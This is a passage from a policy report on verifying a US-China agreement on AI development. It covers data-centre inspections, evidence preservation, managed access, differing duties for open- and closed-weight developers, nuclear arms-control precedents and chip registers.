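AI servers would be hard to remove before a challenge inspection. With eight chips to a server, the 29,000 chips needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP fill some 3,600 servers of about 130 kilograms each, or 470 tonnes of equipment. Under the chemical convention's timetable, the host would have about 48 hours between learning the location and facing inspectors at the perimeter. To empty the building by then, it would have to remove 75 servers an hour, probably in view of the other side's satellites, and it would leave behind the cooling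 plant, transformers and cabling. Timings close to the convention's would therefore be enough for inspectors who only wanted to know whether an undeclared building was an AI data centre.

A host can destroy digital evidence almost at once. It can stop a training run in seconds, and cutting the power erases the chips' working memory. If the stored files are encrypted, deleting the key makes all of them unreadable, however large they are. The host could also send the evidence elsewhere. A connection of 100 gigabits per second would transfer a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds, and the 10-terabyte saved state of a training run in about 13 minutes. The convention's 120 hours of warning would be enough time to transfer that saved state more than 500 times.

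The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 allowed even longer delays. Alterman describes how demands for "anytime, anyplace" inspections gave way to managed access, and the final terms permitted up to 24 days of argument over a suspected site. Supporters could reply that traces of uranium are very hard to clean up, but a deleted training log leaves no comparable residue.

The evidence has to be secured before anyone requests an inspection, because even inspectors waiting outside the gate would arrive too late. At declared sites, a sealed meter could record power use continuously, and the operator could give the other side a hash of its logs every day. When a challenge arrived, the host would have to leave the machines running and preserve every file. Inspectors could then open the sealed record and compare it with what they found. Wasil and colleagues think detecting forbidden training at a data centre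 would probably require chips that keep activity logs, and they list doctored logs as the obvious way to cheat. A daily hash would stop the operator from rewriting old entries undetected, but it would not reveal entries that were false from the start.

The meter would at least show a sudden shutdown during the notice period. A fault could have caused it, so the shutdown should not count as proof of cheating, but the host would have to explain it and show the repair records. An undeclared site would have no meter and no hashes, so inspectors might prove that the site existed but never learn what was trained there. This is another reason to make an undeclared site a violation in itself.

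### What could the host shield?

Managed access would need different rules for AI. The right to log off computers is mostly harmless in a chemical plant, but in a data centre it would let the host switch off what inspectors came to examine. The host could instead turn screens away and bar inspectors from using keyboards while an agreed program ran and displayed a single answer. The host could reasonably hide weights, customers' conversations, the text of training data, and the code of permitted projects, but should not be able to hide the number and type of chips, how they are connected, their power use, or when jobs started and stopped.

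The operators of a military data centre may be unwilling to show even that much. They could let inspectors choose a few halls at random, count the racks there, and look for the dense, fast cabling that large training runs need. This would reveal little about the work itself but give some evidence about whether the hardware suited a forbidden run, although a large cluster could still have a permitted use. The transparency-security trade-off would remain severe for any site where the size of the cluster revealed a military capability.

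Both sides would need to practise before an actual dispute. Britain and Norway tested managed access in a nuclear weapon dismantlement exercise in June 2009, with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, playing the nuclear state (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). American and Chinese engineers could rehearse the same way at an ordinary data centre with a harmless open model, taking turns trying to hide a training run.

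The rule for starting an inspection would also have to change. Two rivals have no neutral council of 41 members, and a joint committee with a veto on each side would let either one block any inspection. A fixed yearly quota would avoid the vote by letting each government visit perhaps six sites of its choice without giving reasons. The agreement could also require each government to use at least some of its visits. Inspectors would then have made routine visits before a serious suspicion arose, and a search that found nothing would not embarrass anyone.

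In the United States, the government might still have to go to court. Tucker notes that American officials must obtain a separate warrant for each private site owner who refuses a chemical inspection. A property company can own a data centre while a cloud provider runs the machines and a laboratory rents them. Congress would have to set the rules for inspectors' access in advance, because the files could be deleted before a judge read the first warrant application.

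## What exchange of access could both sides accept?

Before the Shenzhen summit, Scott Bessent said he wanted a relationship with China based on "balance and reciprocity", as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reported. In an AI agreement, that could mean identical duties, such as opening the same kinds of records to the same number of inspectors. It could also mean different duties that leave each side about equally confident that the other is keeping its promises.

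### Identical duties or equal confidence?

Identical duties are easier to write and to defend at home, but they can be very unequal in practice. In an exchange of weights, for example, OpenAI would give up a great deal, while Moonshot would give up almost nothing because it already publishes its weights.

The formula for the chance of detecting a violation, d = qw + (1 − q)h, gives a rough idea of what it would take for both sides to be equally confident. In the earlier example of a violation that seldom shows in a released model (q = 0.3), testers with the weights had a 31% chance of detecting it. If testers can reach the model only through its developer's service, the chance that testing finds a violation that does show (w) falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and the overall chance of detection falls to 16%.

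To raise both to 60%, other kinds of checking would have to increase h, the chance of finding a violation that does not show, from 0.1 to 0.51 for the open developer and to 0.73 for the closed one. If the closed developer let testers use its weights on its own premises, it would also need only 0.51. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that publishing weights should exempt a developer from some inspection, but far from all of it.

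Equal confidence would be hard to establish because nobody can measure h, and the two governments would argue about whether they had reached it. Giving them different duties can also make one side look lower in rank, which many states have resented about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025, would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, but according to its notes, this could hurt the agreement if members saw it as unfair.

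One way around this is a single rule that developers can satisfy in different ways. For example, the rule could require every developer to let the other side's testers run agreed tests on the exact weights of every model it releases. A developer that had published the weights would already comply, and a closed developer could comply by providing a sealed machine. The rule would not name any country, and it would apply to Alibaba's closed models as well as Anthropic's. The table applies the same approach to the five kinds of commitment.

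| Commitment | What the open side would still have to show | What the closed side would have to show | Who bears the greater cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data left out | Its training data, for a search inside a shared facility, and samples of the run to repeat | The same, with its final weights passing through the facility too | The closed side, which risks its weights as well as its data |
| Methods avoided | Training code, grading instructions and samples of the run | The same | About equal |
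| Limits on compute | Accounts of all its chip-hours, and access to its data centres | The same | Whichever side has more to hide about its chips, such as smuggled ones |
| Limits on capability or pace | Scores and sealed tests for models it has not released | The same, plus sealed tests of its released models without their safeguards | The closed side, by a wide margin |
| Tests before release | Dated test results, and a wait before publication | Dated test results, and proof that the model in service is the one tested | The open side, which cannot correct a mistake after release |

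The two middle columns differ less than one might expect, because most of the promises concern things that no developer publishes.

### Rewards for publishing and for hiding

An agreement could easily change what developers publish. Anyone can test a published model, so its developer will face more accusations, and some will be false. Suppose 20 groups each run a different test on an honest developer's model, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one group wrongly reports a violation. A developer that expected this might not publish its next model. But if the agreement rewarded publication with fewer inspections, a developer could publish a modest model and keep a stronger one secret.

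The following rules are this report's own analysis and do not come from a published proposal. Only results from tests that both sides had chosen in advance, with known error rates, would count as findings. Other people's results could oblige the developer to answer questions but could not by themselves establish a breach. These rules would not protect the developer from copyright suits or bad publicity, so publishing weights would still carry some extra risk.

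Publishing a model's weights would exempt a developer only from sealed testing of those weights. The developer would still have to list its other models, account for its chip-hours and accept visits, as a closed developer would. A developer that stopped publishing would have to offer its next model for sealed tests on the day of release, so that withholding the weights would not reduce scrutiny.

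The agreement should aim to leave publishing weights about as attractive as it would be without the agreement. Published models are easier to check, but rewarding publication would give developers a reason to release dangerous models that they would otherwise have withheld.

### After a violation

A closed developer can change or withdraw a model, and a government can force it to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew Mythos and Fable from public release. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) complain in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the order was too vague to show whether it covered the models, their use or both. The order still worked, but no government could have withdrawn a model that people had already downloaded.

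Early detection prevents more harm when the developer can still withdraw the model. Suppose a model does harm at a steady rate and would remain dangerous for 24 months, until defences catch up. If testers discover the violation after three months and the developer withdraws the service, the public suffers three months of harm. If the developer has published the weights, the public suffers all 24 months. Finding the violation a month earlier would cut the harm from the closed model by a third, but it would do little to reduce the harm from the open one, beyond giving defenders longer to prepare.

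The important checks on an open-weight developer have to come before release. The developer could register a hash of the finished model, give the file to testers in both countries and wait perhaps 30 days before publishing. The rival government would get the model a month early, but the developer would lose little if it was about to publish anyway. A closed developer could release sooner but would need checks for as long as the service ran, because it can change the model at any time.

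Withdrawal is also a weaker remedy than it looks from abroad, because Beijing could see that an American company had stopped offering a model, but not whether the company still used it for its own research. The company would have to open its internal job logs to show that this research use had stopped.

Once the weights are public, remedies can only affect what the developer does next. It might face longer waits and more frequent inspections, or the other country might suspend a matching duty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft lists extra monitoring, surrender of hardware and sanctions. But the governing council it would create would at first consist only of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so the accused country could block any of these. In practice, each side would have to rely on what it could do alone.

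### From a working group to a full halt

The least demanding proposal, the Carnegie Endowment's "AI safety in parallel" (2026), requires no access. The two countries would share limited information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities. They would do this through the official dialogue and discuss less sensitive subjects in unofficial meetings of experts.

Loke and Casper's proposal in The Wire China goes a little further. Policy and technical experts from both countries would meet regularly to compare concerns and practices, with advice from leading developers. If that went well, they would write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and help clear up misunderstandings. Limits on both open and closed models might follow.

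This could begin quickly and without a treaty, but the first standards would apply mainly to Chinese companies, which publish most of the leading open-weight models. Loke and Casper themselves warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. The offer would be fairer if American laboratories ran the same tests on their closed models before release and shared the results. Trump and Xi could set up such a group at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne reports they are due to meet again.

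The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the official dialogue to prepare for verification. The two governments would draft common guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. They would also discuss which verification technologies they might use, and whether to audit each other or rely on a third party. The institute cites as a precedent the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which American and Chinese companies signed in Seoul in 2024.

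Joint research on verification would require somewhat more contact. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge fields of research by whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They find verification comparatively suitable. One remaining risk is that engineers who help to build a monitor also learn how to evade it, but both sides would gain this knowledge and both would have to accept the same equipment.

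The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is at the other extreme. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, and ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a joint technical body would see all the code and data and could demand copies of the model. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each run in writing before it started.

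The draft would give open and closed developers the same duties, but it is unclear how well it would protect closed models. Under one article, no member gains access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. Another requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered. Since that body may hold copies of models, a closed developer would need to know which article takes precedence.

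The draft contains little about publishing weights. It bans the publication of forbidden research, but its articles on training and research set no rule for releasing a new model that complies with the limits. It treats the use of powerful models already published as impossible to stop, but caps their further training at 10^23 FLOP. Training below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, and that much compute is enough to train Kimi K3 on about 16 billion tokens, some 50 times the amount in the main relearning experiment. The cap could therefore prevent major upgrades, but probably not the removal of safeguards.

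A halt would also preserve unequal access to models. Americans could keep using China's best published models, while the stronger American models stayed with their owners. Beijing would probably want something in return, and the draft contains one large concession. Sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, with the technical body tracking each chip. That would end most current American chip controls on China in exchange for monitoring.

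The draft acknowledges that the political will for a halt does not exist, and its staged plan starts with transparency measures. The other proposals could supply those measures even if the two countries never went on to a halt.

### Trying the methods first

The United States and the Soviet Union once settled an argument about how to verify a nuclear treaty by testing the competing methods together. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it for more than 15 years, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from abroad. Soviet officials favoured seismometers, which work at a distance, while the Reagan administration wanted CORRTEX, a method that required access to the test site.

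For CORRTEX, engineers lowered a long cable into a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and electrical pulses sent down it showed how much was left at each moment. A larger explosion drives the shock outwards faster, so the engineers could work out the explosion's size from how fast the cable shortened.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions, the first in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The scientists used both the on-site cable method and seismic measurement. In 1990 the two governments agreed on a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests as well as seismic measurement. It also let the host fit devices that stopped the cable from picking up information about the bomb's design. The treaty took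 effect that December.

Both countries took a turn as host and as inspector, and neither had to give up its preferred verification method beforehand. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the superpowers had already agreed on a limit and were arguing only about how to check it. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on an AI limit, so they have less reason to bear the cost of an experiment. But an AI experiment could be much cheaper and more informative than a nuclear one.

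Each country could train a small model that does not need to be kept secret. The other side's engineers would try to determine the model's training data, methods and compute, first from the weights alone and then with power sensors and recomputation. The host would plant a violation in some of the training runs. Afterwards it would reveal what it had done, so both governments would know how often each verification method had been wrong. The American half could take place in the fully verifiable data centre that the Institute for Progress wants government and industry to build.

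### Would China keep its side?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that no such agreement could work because American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They accuse China of taking the benefits of trade agreements and using state power to stop other countries from enforcing the obligations.

The difference between the two legal systems is real, but this evidence is indirect because its arms control examples are German and Soviet, not Chinese. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer test. China has accepted routine inspections of its chemical industry under the convention since 1997, but the US State Department has said it cannot certify that China complies fully.

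The best reply to the sceptics is that an agreement could proceed in short steps, with each side taking its next step only after verifying the other's last. This would not depend on China's honesty. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but other governments knew about those violations and did nothing, which is an argument for deciding on the response in advance. Short steps would not help against a secret model that no method could find, and the sceptics' case remains strong on that point.

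Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China is behind in frontier models and chips, so any general slowdown would help it catch up. They are right that a common ceiling would bind the leading American laboratories first. But the American lead may not last anyway. The Institute for Progress puts it at about eight months and estimates that the compute needed for a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a Chinese developer could match today's American models in eight months with about a fifth of the compute. This argument will persuade only people who think an unrestrained race is dangerous. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

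Their last argument is that AI cannot be verified, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". This is a good objection to limits on how people use AI, but a weaker one to limits on large training runs, which need thousands of chips. Their own alternative, to deny China chips, cloud computing and skilled people, also depends on keeping track of those things. They say this tracking works badly at present, and cite a review of public tenders in which at least 11 Chinese organisations sought restricted American chips through cloud services. A reliable register of chips would help to enforce both export restrictions and limits on training runs.

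### Chip controls and spies

That overlap is a problem for Beijing, because whatever helps Washington count chips for an agreement also helps it enforce its export controls. In one report, the Institute for Progress recommends both verification talks and tighter chip controls, the latter partly because a longer American lead would give Washington more leverage. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that tighter controls were the real aim. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Washington kept the controls out of the September talks. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the controls were still in dispute after Shenzhen.

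According to Loke and Casper, Chinese policymakers also value open-weight models partly because the models weaken the effect of these controls. An agreement that restricted the models but left the controls in place would therefore deprive China of some of the models' other benefits and make the controls more effective.

The two governments could at least promise not to use inspection data to enforce export controls, and not to penalize anyone for chips declared in the first few months, even smuggled ones. Beijing might not believe the promise, so the register could hold a hash of each chip's serial number combined with a secret code. Inspectors could then match any chip they picked to its entry, but could not trace the whole list back to the sellers. This would make undeclared chips harder to find, because sellers' records are one of the better ways to find them. Washington would also dislike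 an amnesty for smuggling, but without one China would have a strong reason to leave smuggled chips off the list, and those are the chips most useful for a secret project.

The older objection is that access enables espionage, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft gives some reason to take it seriously. The draft would gather nearly all AI chips into declared sites, partly so that other countries could disable the chips if necessary. As a last resort, it permits sabotage and military strikes. A Chinese general might well conclude that declaring the sites would help other countries target them.

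The best approach is to ask for less access. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, so declaring them reveals fairly little, but the draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Amodo Design proposes checking a few narrow claims while the developer withholds its weights and data, and Dong has argued in Beijing for proofs that reveal neither. The two sides could probably agree more easily on methods like these than on teams of foreign inspectors. But a threshold high enough to reassure the Chinese army would also leave more small sites unmonitored, and those sites will matter more as models come to need less compute.
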